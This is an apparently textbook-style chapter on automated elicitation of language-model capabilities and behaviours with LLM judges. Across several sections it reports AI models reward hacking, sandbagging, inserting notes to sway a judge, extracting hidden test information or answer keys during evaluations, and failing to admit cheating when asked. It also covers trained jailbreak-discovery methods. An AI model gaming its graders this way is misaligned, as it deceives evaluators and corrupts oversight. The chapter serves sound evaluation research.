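Greenblatt and colleagues saw something like this in a side experiment. They replaced the test results for programs with GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings of each program's correctness on a scale from 1 to 5. Training went faster at first, but the model's programs eventually got worse because the highest-rated ones were not always correct. This is reward hacking, which means raising a score without doing what it was meant to measure. They could detect it because they still ran the programs to measure the model's real performance.

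*Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* (2026) tested this more directly by using weaker models to supervise the training of a sandbagging model on mathematics, graduate-level science and competitive programming. Reinforcement learning alone almost always led to reward hacking. Fine-tuning the model first on the weaker models' demonstrations broke the sandbagging behavior and made reinforcement learning work reliably, but only if the model couldn't distinguish training from later use.

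These tasks have correct answers, so evaluators can tell a real recovery of the capability from reward hacking. An evaluator who uses a judge because there is no answer key couldn't tell the two apart from the score, since it would rise in both cases.

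## Automated elicitation with a judge in the loop

Elicitation by hand is slow, because a person has to think of every new prompt and read every response. Automated elicitation gives both jobs to models. A proposer, which is a language model or a search algorithm, writes the attempts, and a judge grades the results in a loop:

1. The proposer writes an attempt, such as a prompt, a scaffold or a new task.
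2. The target model responds.
3. The judge scores the response against a rubric.
4. The score selects the next attempt or trains the proposer to write better ones.

The loop continues until the budget runs out or the scores stop rising. The target model usually stays the same, unlike in the experiments on password-locked models, which used the grades to train the target.

At the end, researchers report the best attempt, a success rate or a list of abilities. Suppose the judge passes 3 of 200 attempts at a puzzle. The best attempt is evidence that the model can solve the puzzle, the success rate is 1.5%, and the list gains one entry. If the judge was wrong to pass one of the three, the success rate should be 1.0% and the entry on the list still holds, but the best attempt may be the incorrect one.

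### Searching over prompts

The simplest version searches for a better prompt without training a model. In June 2026, Fulcrum Research tested how well language models do this. *Inverse Rubric Optimization* introduces the setting, in which one model, the proposer, writes a prompt and another model follows it to produce a batch of outputs. A judge scores the outputs by a rubric that the proposer can't see, and each scored output uses one label from a fixed budget. The proposer studies the scores and revises its prompt. When it submits a final version, the judge scores new outputs from that prompt.

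The main experiments used five hidden rubrics. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote poems, and Claude Opus 4.6 was both the proposer and the judge. The researchers were trying to elicit the proposer's skill at searching, not Haiku's skill at writing poems, so they changed the proposer's instructions and scaffold.

By default, the proposer stopped well before it had used up its budget of 10,000 labels. Two changes together made it continue for much longer and roughly doubled the final score. First, a prompt told the proposer that the task was learnable, that near-perfect scores were possible and that it should test very different hypotheses. Second, whenever the proposer tried to submit, the scaffold ended its session and started a new one with the saved prompt, a summary and all the earlier results.

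The prompt helped the proposer learn more from each label but didn't make it use more labels. With GPT-5.5 as the proposer and a budget of 1,000 labels, a note that the task was learnable raised the score from 0.133 to 0.412 on the researchers' normalised scale. The handoff mainly kept the proposer working, but simply forcing it to continue was less effective. When the researchers withheld the final evaluation until the proposer had used 95% of its labels, it used the rest to rescore prompts it had already tried. When the scaffold answered every submission with an instruction to work harder, the proposer claimed in 13 of 15 runs that it had reached a plateau or run out of ideas, although on average more than half the budget remained. Someone who ran only the default version could have mistaken an early stop for the limit of the model's ability.

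The judge's scores are correct by definition here, because the task is to maximize them. If the judge gives long poems higher scores, a prompt that asks for long poems is a correct solution, whereas in a capability test the same scoring would be length bias. The doubled scores are therefore evidence of better searching, not of better poems. A prompt can still score high by chance on one batch of poems, but scoring the final prompt on new poems guards against this.

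What counts as cheating is debatable even here. According to a researcher's post copied on Backlist, Claude Fable tried to sway the judge by having the poems include a note addressed to the judge. The researcher calls this reward hacking, but if the note had worked, it would have been a correct solution by the task's own definition.

OpenAI uses a similar search to find out what a reward model has learned to reward. The search looks for the rubric that makes a judge agree most often with the reward model's choices between pairs of answers. The reward model's biases are part of what the search is meant to find, so they don't count as errors here either.

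### Training the proposer

A search over prompts starts from scratch for each new goal, whereas a trained proposer can learn a strategy once and use it for many goals. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) trained such proposers, which they call investigators. An investigator reads a description of a behaviour and writes a single prompt intended to produce it in the target model, which was Llama 3.1 8B in most experiments.

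The reward depends on how the researchers describe the behaviour. If they want an exact text y, the reward for a prompt x is

log p(y | x),

the logarithm of the probability that the target model writes y after reading x. This needs no judge. If the behaviour could take many forms, the researchers write a rubric question R with a desired answer a, and the reward is

log p_v(a | R, y),

where y is now the target's response and p_v is the probability that the judge gives the desired answer. For example, R may ask whether the response supports the claim that matadors wave red capes because red angers bulls, with "yes" as the desired answer. Using the judge's probability instead of its verdict makes small improvements visible. If a new prompt raises the probability of "yes" from 2% to 10%, the verdict is still "no", but the reward rises by log 5, or about 1.6.

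The training has three stages. First, the target model responds to a large number of ordinary prompts, and the investigator learns to guess each prompt from the response. Collecting these pairs takes little compute, because producing a response from a prompt is much easier than finding a prompt for a given response. Second, the investigator writes several prompts for each goal, and direct preference optimisation makes it more likely to write those with higher rewards. The third stage repeats the second with a penalty for prompts that earlier versions of the investigator would have written.

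The penalty encourages variety. Without it, some investigators mostly learned to tell the target to repeat the desired text, which produces the text but reveals little about the target.

For rubrics, Li and colleagues first trained a model to write responses that the judge scores highly, and then trained the investigator to find prompts that lead the target to write those responses. Rewarding the investigator directly for the judge's score of the target's responses worked much worse.

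They tried this on 3,600 rubrics based on common misconceptions from the TruthfulQA benchmark and 3,804 based on descriptions of mental disorders from the DSM-5, the American psychiatric manual. The table shows how often the best of 25 prompts succeeded.

| Investigator | Misconceptions | Signs of a disorder |
|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 81.7% | 75.5% |
| With preference training | 83.7% | 80.6% |
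| All stages | 85.2% | 80.7% |

The first stage produced most of the success, and the reinforcement learning that gives the method its appeal added only 3.5 and 5.2 percentage points. Having 25 tries also raises the success rate a lot. If every prompt had the same independent chance of success, about 7% would be enough to reach 85% overall.

Llama 3.1 8B was both the target and the judge in these experiments, and some of its verdicts are questionable. One of the paper's examples uses the misconception that people bitten by a vampire turn into vampires. The investigator's prompt was the opening of a first-person story about such a bite, and the target continued in the same style. The paper presents this as a hallucination, but most readers would call it fiction. The 85.2% therefore probably overstates how often the target could be led to assert something false.

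A judge can also prevent reward hacking. In the paper's tests with harmful requests, the basic reward was the probability that the target would begin by agreeing to help. A target can agree and then write nothing harmful, so the researchers added a judge to the reward to check the full response. They used a separate judge to measure the success rates they reported for these requests, and they acknowledge that it was prone to some false positives.

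### The propensity bound

A trained proposer needs some successes to learn from. Suppose one prompt produces a behaviour in one response out of a million and another in one out of 10,000. The second produces it a hundred times as often, but if the judge checks 100 responses to each prompt, it will almost certainly find no example of the behaviour in either set. Both prompts then get the same reward, so the proposer can't learn to prefer the second.

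Schwettmann, in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, describes how Transluce, a non-profit research lab that took part in the investigator work, deals with this. A second model, the proposal model, writes responses that show the behaviour more readily than the target's do. The proposer then gets a higher reward for prompts that make those responses more likely in the target. *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (2026) gives the reward as

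reward = λS(x, y) + log p(y | x) − log q(y | x),

where y is a response from the proposal model, S is the judge's score, λ sets the weight of that score, and p and q are the probabilities of the response under the target and the proposal model.

For instance, let S be 1, λ be 20 and log q be −40. If the target's log probability for the response is −60 under one prompt and −52 under another, the rewards are 20 − 60 + 40 = 0 and 20 − 52 + 40 = 8. The second prompt gets the higher reward, even though the target would almost never write this response after either prompt.

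Transluce calls the method the propensity bound, or PRBO, because the average reward also gives a lower limit on how strongly the target shows the behaviour by itself. In symbols,

log E_p[e^(λS)] ≥ E_q[λS + log p − log q],

where E_p is an average over the target's responses and E_q an average over the proposal model's. The inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms. With a pass/fail judge and λ = 20, an average reward of 8 guarantees that the judge would pass at least (e⁸ − 1)/(e²⁰ − 1) of the target's own responses, or about 6 in a million. Finding that out by sampling would take hundreds of thousands of responses.

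Once the prompts start to work, the target's own responses become useful too. A combined reward takes the larger of the reward above and λ times the judge's score for a response from the target, then subtracts log 2 so that the result is still a valid lower bound.

The method requires the target's probability for a text that another model wrote, which anyone can compute for an open-weight model but not for most commercial ones. Transluce's summary, on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, so lists open-weight models such as Llama and Qwen. The guarantee also applies only to the judge's scores. If the judge passes responses that don't show the behaviour, the bound still holds for how often the target produces responses that this judge would pass, but the target may show the behaviour far less often.

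### Behaviours and abilities

The loop that investigators use to elicit a model's behaviours can also test its capabilities, but a success then shows what the model can do rather than what it does.

For a behaviour, the main question is how often it occurs. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) present an Anthropic tool that generates scenarios for a behaviour the researcher chooses and measures how frequent and severe it is. They tested 16 models for four behaviours and report that the tool's results correlate strongly with their own hand labels. Transluce now searches for behaviours on a large scale. *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026) lists over 1,300 patterns of behaviour that automated methods elicited.

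*BLOOM-WILT* points out that rare behaviours matter because a deployed model handles far more conversations than any test can simulate. But the rate of a behaviour under elicitation doesn't show how often it occurs in ordinary use. The method in *BLOOM-WILT* raised the average presence of self-harm encouragement in Qwen3.5-4B's responses from 51% to 100%, a larger increase than any other elicitation method tested with the same amount of computation. The model did not change, so the increase came entirely from the search.

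Frequency often matters less for an ability than for a behaviour. If a model finds a correct proof once in fifty tries, that may be enough for someone who can check proofs. The source of the success matters more. Telling the target to repeat a text is a valid, if uninteresting, way to elicit the behaviour of writing that text, but a prompt that contains the solution to a problem shows only that the target can copy, as in the example of the French–English dictionary.

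The propensity bound would make this problem worse if researchers used it for abilities. The proposal model would have to write correct solutions, and the proposer would earn a high reward by making the target likely to produce them. The proposer could easily do that by putting part of the solution into the prompt. A judge that sees only the response can't detect this, so it would also have to see the prompt and decide how much help is too much.

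Abilities are also harder to judge than behaviours. A model can recognise flattery without special knowledge, but it has to follow the argument to recognise a correct proof. A judge that works well for behaviours may therefore be unreliable for abilities, even within the same loop.

### Automated Capability Discovery

Everything so far requires a person to decide what to look for. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, leave that to the proposer as well. Their system, ACD, keeps an archive of tasks and adds to it in four steps:

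1. The proposer sees a random sample of the archive and writes a new family of tasks as a Python program, with instructions and a method of scoring.
2. It revises the tasks to remove errors and adjusts their difficulty to what the target can solve.
3. It compares the new family with the most similar ones in the archive and discards it if it is not "interestingly new".
4. The target attempts the tasks several times. If it consistently succeeds, the archive records a capability, and if it consistently fails, a failure.

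Code grades the tasks that have one correct answer, and a judge based on GPT-4o grades the rest. The researchers ran the loop for 5,000 rounds with each of three pairs of models.

| Proposer | Target model | New task families |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 1,330 |
| GPT-4o | Llama 3 8B | 1,395 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | 2,873 |

The first run cost about 10 cents per task, and its tasks fell into 25 groups, from code debugging to legal interpretation. About a fifth of the proposals were still new at the end, so the archive was far from complete. The tasks also depended on which model proposed them. Claude proposed more unusual ones, such as designing a language for an underwater species that communicates by echolocation. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend using several proposers.

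In one success, GPT-4o used 17 clues to solve a variant of Einstein's riddle, a logic puzzle about who lives in which house. The tasks that models failed were often simpler. Asked to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalise them and replace "dog" with "cat", GPT-4o did the first two but left the dog in place. Llama 3 8B repeated the same few deductions about a logic puzzle until it reached its length limit.

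To check the system, the researchers asked online participants to review tasks from the run in which GPT-4o filled all three roles. The participants considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. The judge's verdicts matched theirs with an F1 score of 0.86, where

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

TP is the number of correct answers that the judge passed, FP the number of wrong answers it passed, and FN the number of correct answers it failed. The judge wrongly passed answers more often than it wrongly failed them, and agreement was lower on very difficult tasks.

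An F1 of 0.86 means little without the share of correct answers, because F1 leaves out the wrong answers that the judge correctly failed. If 75 of 100 answers are right, a judge that passes everything also has an F1 of 150/(150 + 25), or 0.86. The online participants may have made mistakes too, particularly on the tasks they found very difficult.

One of the highlighted successes, which the paper presents as surprisingly good spatial reasoning, illustrates the problem. The task was to identify a solid object from three views. The side view was 5 units tall, including a triangular top, and the front view showed that this top was 3 units tall. GPT-4o answered that the object was a square pyramid with its base flat on the ground, a height of 3 and a total height of 5. A pyramid can't have both heights, and the answer doesn't mention the 2-unit block that would have to be under the pyramid.

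The researchers also gave Llama 3 8B the 1,330 tasks from GPT-4o's own run. It did much worse than GPT-4o on tasks that required several steps of reasoning, but the gap was smaller in creative writing. The two models may really be closer in that area, or the judge may have been more lenient with creative answers.

### Successors to ACD

Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli (2025), in *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models*, replaced the open-ended search with a systematic one. In their framework, ACE, the proposer divides a subject into areas and each area into capabilities, then writes tasks with reference solutions. A second call checks every solution, and the system drops the tasks that fail. OpenAI's o4-mini did all of this for mathematics and produced 78 capabilities in 10 areas, with 8,529 tasks.

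Of the nine models tested on the tasks, OpenAI's o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best overall, but o3-mini was slightly ahead in areas such as geometry and probability, and Claude in areas such as linear algebra and differential equations. An average over all of mathematics would have hidden these differences.

The target's answer counts as correct if it matches the reference solution, so the quality of the test depends on how well o4-mini checked its own work. To assess this, Afkanpour and colleagues solved 180 of the tasks by hand.

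| | Solution correct | Solution wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini accepted it | 158 | 1 | 159 |
| o4-mini rejected it | 14 | 7 | 21 |
| Total | 172 | 8 | 180 |

Only one of the 159 accepted solutions was wrong, which is accurate enough to compare models. Most of this accuracy came from the o4-mini that wrote the solutions rather than the one that checked them, since 172 of the 180 solutions were correct before any check. With only eight wrong solutions to detect, the checker's false success rate of one in eight is a very rough estimate. On a subject where o4-mini often gets the solution wrong, the same checker might accept many more wrong solutions.

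The 14 wrongly rejected tasks are a smaller problem, but they may not be a random sample. The program repeatedly rejected valid tasks because it couldn't read reference answers that ran over several lines. A test built this way could contain too few problems with long answers.

To save on testing, ACE can also estimate a target's score on capabilities it hasn't tested. It represents each capability as a point, with similar capabilities close together, and assumes that a model performs similarly on neighbouring ones. In the simplest case, with one tested capability,

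predicted score = m + r(s − m),

where m is the score expected before any testing, s is the measured score and r is the similarity between the two capabilities, from 0 to 1. If m is 70%, s is 80% and r is 0.6, the prediction is 76%. ACE then tests the capability that would most reduce its uncertainty about all the others. This worked on the mathematics tasks, where the predictions for untested capabilities improved as the number of tests grew.

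The most recent successor, *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (Dai, Meinardus and colleagues, 2026), changes the target models as well as the tasks. Its system, AC/DC, starts with several fine-tuned versions of one small open model. It repeatedly merges pairs of models by averaging their weights, adds random changes, and keeps the merged models that do well on different tasks. Meanwhile, a large proposer rewrites the tasks to make them harder, easier or different, depending on how many models solved them.

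The proposer writes each question, its answer and the code that scores it, then tries to solve the question itself to find mistakes. If the proposer is wrong about the subject, its solution and answer key may contain the same error, which this check would miss. The system discards any task that no model solves, which removes many faulty tasks but may also remove very hard ones. Three expert reviewers examined 47 of the tasks and judged 97.8% to be correct and 68.9% to be unlike those in standard benchmarks.

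Dai and colleagues ran AC/DC with four families of models, three from Qwen and one from DeepSeek, and tested the resulting models on ordinary benchmarks with answer keys. Their main measure, coverage, is the share of questions that at least one model in a group answers correctly. Groups of eight merged models averaged 10.2 percentage points more coverage than a single large model of the same family.

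Much of this advantage comes from having eight tries. When one of the original small models answered the same questions eight times, the merged models led it by only 2.0 points. When the merged models had to settle on one answer, they scored only 0.25 points below the large model.

Merged models also solved some individual questions that all the comparison models, including one with 72 billion parameters, missed. Some of these successes may reflect brevity more than new ability. The tests cut answers off at 1,024 tokens, and most of the comparison models ran over that limit on one physics question. AC/DC had used a limit of 512 tokens during evolution, which favoured models that answer concisely.

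### How errors spread

A judge that makes the same mistake in each of these systems would do different kinds of damage, depending on what its score controls.

| System | What the score controls | Effect of a false success | Effect of a missed success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt search | The next prompt and the final choice | The search refines a prompt that doesn't work | The search abandons a prompt that works |
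| Investigator | The proposer's training | The proposer learns to fool the judge | The proposer avoids a strategy that works |
| ACD | The list of capabilities and the difficulty of tasks | The list gains a false entry | The list records a false failure |
| ACE | Which reference solutions the test keeps | Correct answers count as wrong | The test loses a valid task |
| AC/DC | Which models and tasks survive | Models that exploit a flaw survive and multiply | A solvable task looks impossible and disappears |

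In ACD, a person can remove a false entry later by reading the transcript, but an investigator's proposer learns from the judge's error and may use the same trick for goals it has never seen. The two-stage method for rubrics is especially vulnerable to such errors because its first stage trains a model to write whatever the judge scores highly, before the target model has produced anything. If the judge is lenient towards a certain kind of response, this stage will probably teach the model to write it.

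An error in AC/DC can also pass from one generation of models to the next, but AC/DC tests the final models on benchmarks that were not used in the selection. A model that had only exploited faulty scoring code would gain nothing on those benchmarks. ACD has no comparable test because its archive is the result.

Wrong scores hardly affect ACE's search, which is unusual. If a lenient judge raises the measured score in the example above from 80% to 90%, the prediction for the neighbouring capability rises from 76% to 82%. But ACE's uncertainty depends only on the similarities between capabilities, not on their scores, so the error doesn't change which capability comes next, provided the researchers keep the measure of similarity fixed. If they instead used the framework to look for a model's greatest strengths, an option the paper mentions, the search would move towards high scores, including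 those inflated by a lenient judge.

A judge can also fail as a training signal without giving clearly wrong verdicts. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge with 8 billion parameters that was very accurate on a fixed test set. When its scores were used as the reward for training a model, the judge gave nearly the same high score to all four answers in each group the researchers examined. The training algorithm learns from score differences within a group, so it had little to learn from. A judge with 1.7 billion parameters varied its scores more, and the model trained with it was better according to GPT-4o, which graded the final results.

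The researchers examined only eight groups per judge, but the problem could easily arise in elicitation. Early in a search, nearly all the attempts fail, and a judge that gives them all the lowest score is accurate but offers the proposer no guidance. A judge that gives partial credit for signs of progress is more useful for the search, but partial credit would make the final count of successes misleading. Evaluators could therefore use one judge to guide the search and a stricter one to count the successes.

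## When the judge credits an ability the model lacks

Even a strict judge passes some failed attempts, and when real successes are rare, the false ones can easily outnumber them. Let p be the share of attempts that really succeed, s the judge's detection rate and f its false success rate. The judge passes a share s of the successes and a share f of the failures, so the observed success rate is

q = ps + (1 − p)f.

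Suppose a model succeeds on 1% of attempts (p), and the judge passes 90% of successes (s) and 5% of failures (f). Of 1,000 attempts, 10 succeed and the judge passes 9 of them, but it also passes about 50 of the 990 failures. The observed success rate is 5.85%, almost six times the true rate, and only about 15% of the attempts the judge passes are real successes.

Raising the detection rate s to 100% would bring the share of credited successes that are real to only 17%, whereas lowering f to 0.5% would bring it to 65%. For half of them to be real, f can't be much higher than the true success rate p. If the model lacks the ability altogether, p is 0 and q equals f, so this judge would report a success rate of 5%. An evaluator who knows s and f can solve the formula for p if both rates hold for the attempts in question.

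The formula also shows why a rising pass rate is ambiguous. A prompt that raises p from 1% to 3% raises q by 1.7 percentage points. A prompt that leaves p at 1% but raises f from 5% to 6.7% raises q by the same amount, but only because it makes the failures more convincing.

### What a search adds

Automated elicitation can involve hundreds of attempts, each of which gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. If f is 2% and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success among 200 failed attempts is

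1 − (1 − 0.02)²⁰⁰ = 98%.

On average there will be four, so someone who reports only the best attempt will nearly always have a success to report, even if the model lacks the ability.

In practice the errors are rarely independent, because models repeat their mistakes. If the 200 attempts contain only 10 different wrong solutions, with 20 copies of each, and the judge treats all copies of a solution alike, the chance of at least one false success drops to 1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 18%. The average number of false successes is still four, but each mistake by the judge now passes 20 attempts at once. This is more misleading than a single lucky pass because it looks like a fairly reliable ability.

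Picking the highest score causes a similar problem. If 100 attempts all deserve a 6 and the judge's scores scatter around 6 with a standard deviation of 1, the best of them will score about 8.5 on average. This is known as the winner's curse. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, extend the calculation to attempts that differ in quality. The expected overstatement of the winner's score is then

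κe² / √(t² + e²),

where e is the standard deviation of the noise specific to each attempt, t is the standard deviation of the attempts' true quality, and κ depends on the number of attempts (1.03 for 4, 1.77 for 16 and 2.51 for 100). If all attempts are equally good, t is 0 and the overstatement is κe, or about 2.5 standard deviations for 100 attempts. If t equals e, it falls to about 1.8, because part of the winner's lead is real.

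Correlated errors reduce this figure too. If half of the noise variance is common to all attempts, perhaps because the test questions happen to be easy, the overstatement for 100 equally good attempts falls from 2.5 to about 1.8 standard deviations. The common half doesn't affect which attempt wins, but it shifts every score by the same amount, so comparing the attempts can't reveal it.

Hu and Tang measured the effect in small Qwen models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions for tasks such as school mathematics. In each round, the model wrote four new versions, and the system kept the best one if it beat the current version on a fixed set of questions. With a set of 16 questions, the final version scored 13 to 20 percentage points higher on that set than on 600 other questions. With 256 questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points. These tasks had answer keys, so the inflation came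 from the choice of questions alone, and a judge's errors would add to it. The effect can also be small. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) estimates an inflation of 0.9 points in one case on public leaderboards.

### Why bias is worse than noise

Retesting the winning attempt removes inflation caused by noise, but not inflation caused by bias, which can also grow as the search continues.

Length bias is the simplest case. If a judge adds half a point for every extra 100 words, and the prompts being tested don't affect the quality of the answers, a prompt that happens to produce answers 200 words longer gains a point in the first round. The proposer then writes variations on that prompt, and the ones that produce even longer answers score highest in the next round. After three such rounds, the answers are 600 words longer and score three points higher. This can happen even if the proposer has no information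 about the judge's length bias. Scoring each answer ten times wouldn't help and could make the problem worse, because with less noise the search follows the bias more closely.

Confident but wrong technical text can win in the same way. A judge that can't solve a problem has to rely on signs of competence, such as the right vocabulary, a complete list of steps and no expressions of doubt. An instruction to write as a senior biologist and never hedge can produce all of these without adding any knowledge. A judge can easily fail a plan that includes the line "I'm not sure which vector to use", but it is harder to fail the same plan with a plausible guess instead. The instruction leaves the true success rate p unchanged but raises f. In the AISI test with the petunia plans, the judge accepted generic descriptions of the vector, so a search against that judge would not have favored plans for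 naming a suitable one.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports experiments with agents that improve themselves using a judge's scores. In one case, a change that the paper calls "semantically vacuous" raised the measured pass rate for the agent's reasoning from 23.1% to 80.0% because it matched the judge's preferred phrasing.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking is the same effect during training. A search over prompts selects attempts that the judge passes, while training changes the target model to produce more of them.

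Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small Qwen2.5 models on school mathematics problems. A judge determined the reward by deciding whether the final answer was correct. It saw the problem and the model's solution, but no reference answer. The table shows results for the smaller model (half a billion parameters) under three judges. The first two columns of results compare its answers to 200 separate problems before training and after 150 steps. The last column compares samples from before training with answers from steps 101 to 150.

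| Judge | Correct answers | Answers the judge accepted | False success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 33% → 9% | 68% → 100% | 45% → 99% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 33% → 25% | 57% → 91% | 27% → 86% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% | 16% → 47% |

The judges' false success rates rose during training because the model came to give more of the kinds of wrong answer they accept, not because the judges changed. A false success rate therefore depends on both the judge and the attempts, so a rate that evaluators measure before a search may be far too low for the attempts the search produces.

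The accepted answers were often fluent solutions with an ordinary mistake. In one, three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The model worked out all three numbers correctly but gave their sum as 31 instead of 41, and the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted the answer.

Wang also trained both models with rewards for answers that were actually correct. The larger model's accuracy rose by 5.4 points, whereas training with the strongest judge had left it at 61%. The smaller model showed no detectable gain even with correct rewards, so its lack of improvement under the strongest judge may not be due to the judge. Its fall to 9% under the weakest judge is much harder to attribute to anything else.

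A judge usually has several flaws, and which one training exploits first depends on both how often the model's answers exploit each flaw and how often the judge accepts those answers. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) multiplies the two rates. In a training step with 256 attempts, a flaw that is exploited in 2% of attempts, 60% of which the judge accepts, produces about 3.1 false rewards. A flaw that is exploited in 1% of attempts, 90% of which the judge accepts, produces about 2.3, so training should find the first flaw sooner.

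The product correctly predicted the first flaw in all 12 of the main training runs in which the model exploited the judge, while the judge's acceptance rate alone predicted it in only 6. The flaws were crude, such as an answer consisting of a single opening bracket, and some judges accepted them even with the correct answer to compare against. But Lyu and colleagues had to teach the model these flaws by fine-tuning, because only 19 of its 174,760 ordinary responses contained one. The experiment is therefore good evidence about which flaw a model will exploit first, but provides little evidence about how often training would discover one unaided. In several runs, a second flaw with a higher acceptance rate surged later, so fixing the first one may not be enough.

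All the exploitation happened on hard problems, which the model had originally solved only once or twice in eight tries. The training algorithm compares attempts in groups of eight, and on a hard problem a false success may be the only attempt in its group to earn a reward. The false success then affects the model's training about 2.6 times as strongly as it would on an easy problem. Eliciting a hidden capability usually means searching on hard problems, since the model rarely succeeds at first.

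### METR's three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

Code that grades answers can have loopholes too, and how evaluators treat runs that exploit them can completely change a result. In June, METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR was trying to measure the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need.

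GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent scaffold. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Cheating runs count as | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
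|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The choice would matter less for an ordinary success rate. If a model solves 50 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 20 and fails 30, the three methods give 50%, 62.5% and 70%. A time horizon is more sensitive because it depends heavily on the longest tasks. METR had warned in January that its test contained relatively few tasks that the latest models couldn't do, and excluding the cheating runs left no data for several of the long tasks.

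Counting the cheating runs as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Counting them as failures is safer but may understate the model's ability, because it might have managed the task without cheating. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied.

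The scoring rule can also affect comparisons between models, because some cheat much more than others. On CheatBench, a test from the Center for AI Safety, the probability of cheating was 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, 39% for Muse Spark 1.3 and 78% for Grok, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'*. CheatBench is designed to measure cheating, so rates on other tests may differ.

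Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the November version of METR's test adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The long tasks should make the top of the scale more informative, but success on open-ended tasks is harder to verify. One new task required models to score philosophical arguments, as a judge does, and they did worse than people.

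### Finding cheating in transcripts

METR could compare the three scores only because it had identified the cheating runs. Reading every transcript takes too long, so evaluators have begun to use language models to find cheating as well. *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) explains how the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched records of its past programming and hacking tests.

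Each reviewer model received the transcript, the original score, the intended solution and a rubric with examples of what did and didn't count as cheating. For any cheating it found, it gave a confidence rating from 1 to 10, a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages. CAISI averaged the confidence ratings of several reviewers and reported detections with an average of at least 5. People then checked every case of successful cheating in the published results.

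Hamin and Edelman, who describe the project for CAISI, divide the cases into two types. In solution contamination, the model finds information that reveals the answer. GPT-5, for example, downloaded a published walkthrough of a hacking challenge and copied the secret string it was supposed to find. In grader gaming, the model satisfies the scoring code without doing the task. GPT-4o was supposed to make a server unresponsive by exploiting a particular vulnerability, but instead it flooded the server with random data until the server stopped responding.

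Successful cheating was uncommon, accounting for at least 0.3% of the runs on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and 4.8% on CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, the test with the vulnerable servers. Low rates can still matter when real successes are rare. If a model solves 1% of the tasks legitimately and passes another 0.3% by cheating, cheating accounts for almost a quarter of its apparent successes.

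The reviewers are judges too, so the formula for q applies to them. Suppose 0.3% of transcripts contain successful cheating, and a reviewer detects 90% of these but also flags 2% of the honest ones. Only about 12% of the transcripts it flags will contain successful cheating. Human checks can remove the false alarms, which is probably why CAISI preferred to begin with "overzealous" reviewers and tighten the rubric later. But nobody checks the transcripts that reviewers don't flag, so the published rates are lower bounds. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* explains that giving the reviewers the intended solution made them much more reliable.

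Reviewers work better on some tasks than on others. In *EvilGenie* (2025), which tests for reward hacking in contest programming, GPT-5 raised one false alarm on the unambiguous problems and caught every case the researchers knew of. They expect detection to be harder in larger programs with more complicated goals, and cite other work in which judges did worse.

Asking the target model whether it cheated is not a reliable way to detect cheating. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes hacking tests in which every model tried to cheat at least some of the time. The models didn't reliably report this when asked, described it as wrong less than half the time, and often left it out of their written reasoning. AISI uses a model to monitor the transcripts, along with manual review. It says that, to the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated its published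 results, but this assurance depends on how well those methods detect cheating.

Impossible tasks offer a more direct test, because p is 0 and every success is therefore false. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* reports an accidental example. Some of its self-improving agents had found the answer key and scored 100% on 47 contract-analysis cases, including one that no honest agent could pass. The same agent instructions scored 68.1% in a clean environment without tools. This test only reveals loopholes that the impossible tasks share with the real ones, and a model may behave differently if it notices that a task can't be solved.

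### Rerunning the winning attempt

The basic safeguard is to run the winning attempt again on fresh tasks and have a different grader score the results. Fresh tasks remove the luck of selection, because nobody chose the attempt for its score on them. The different grader is needed because the original judge's bias would carry over to the new tasks. A prompt that adds 600 words to every answer will add them there too, and a judge that scores long answers too highly will still do so.

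In the example of 200 failed attempts with four false successes, a second grader that wrongly passes 2% of failed attempts, independently of the first judge, would pass an average of 0.08 of the four. If the second grader shares some of the first judge's weaknesses and passes half of the four, two false successes remain.

An evaluator who retests ten prompts on fresh tasks and reports the one that passes is using those tasks to select a prompt, so they no longer test it independently. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026), Zhang, Zhou and colleagues address this by fixing a shortlist of prompts at the end of the search, then repeatedly splitting a new set of questions in two. They use one part to decide how much weight each prompt gets and the other to calculate the score. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, this sometimes changed whether the tuned prompt appeared better than the default.

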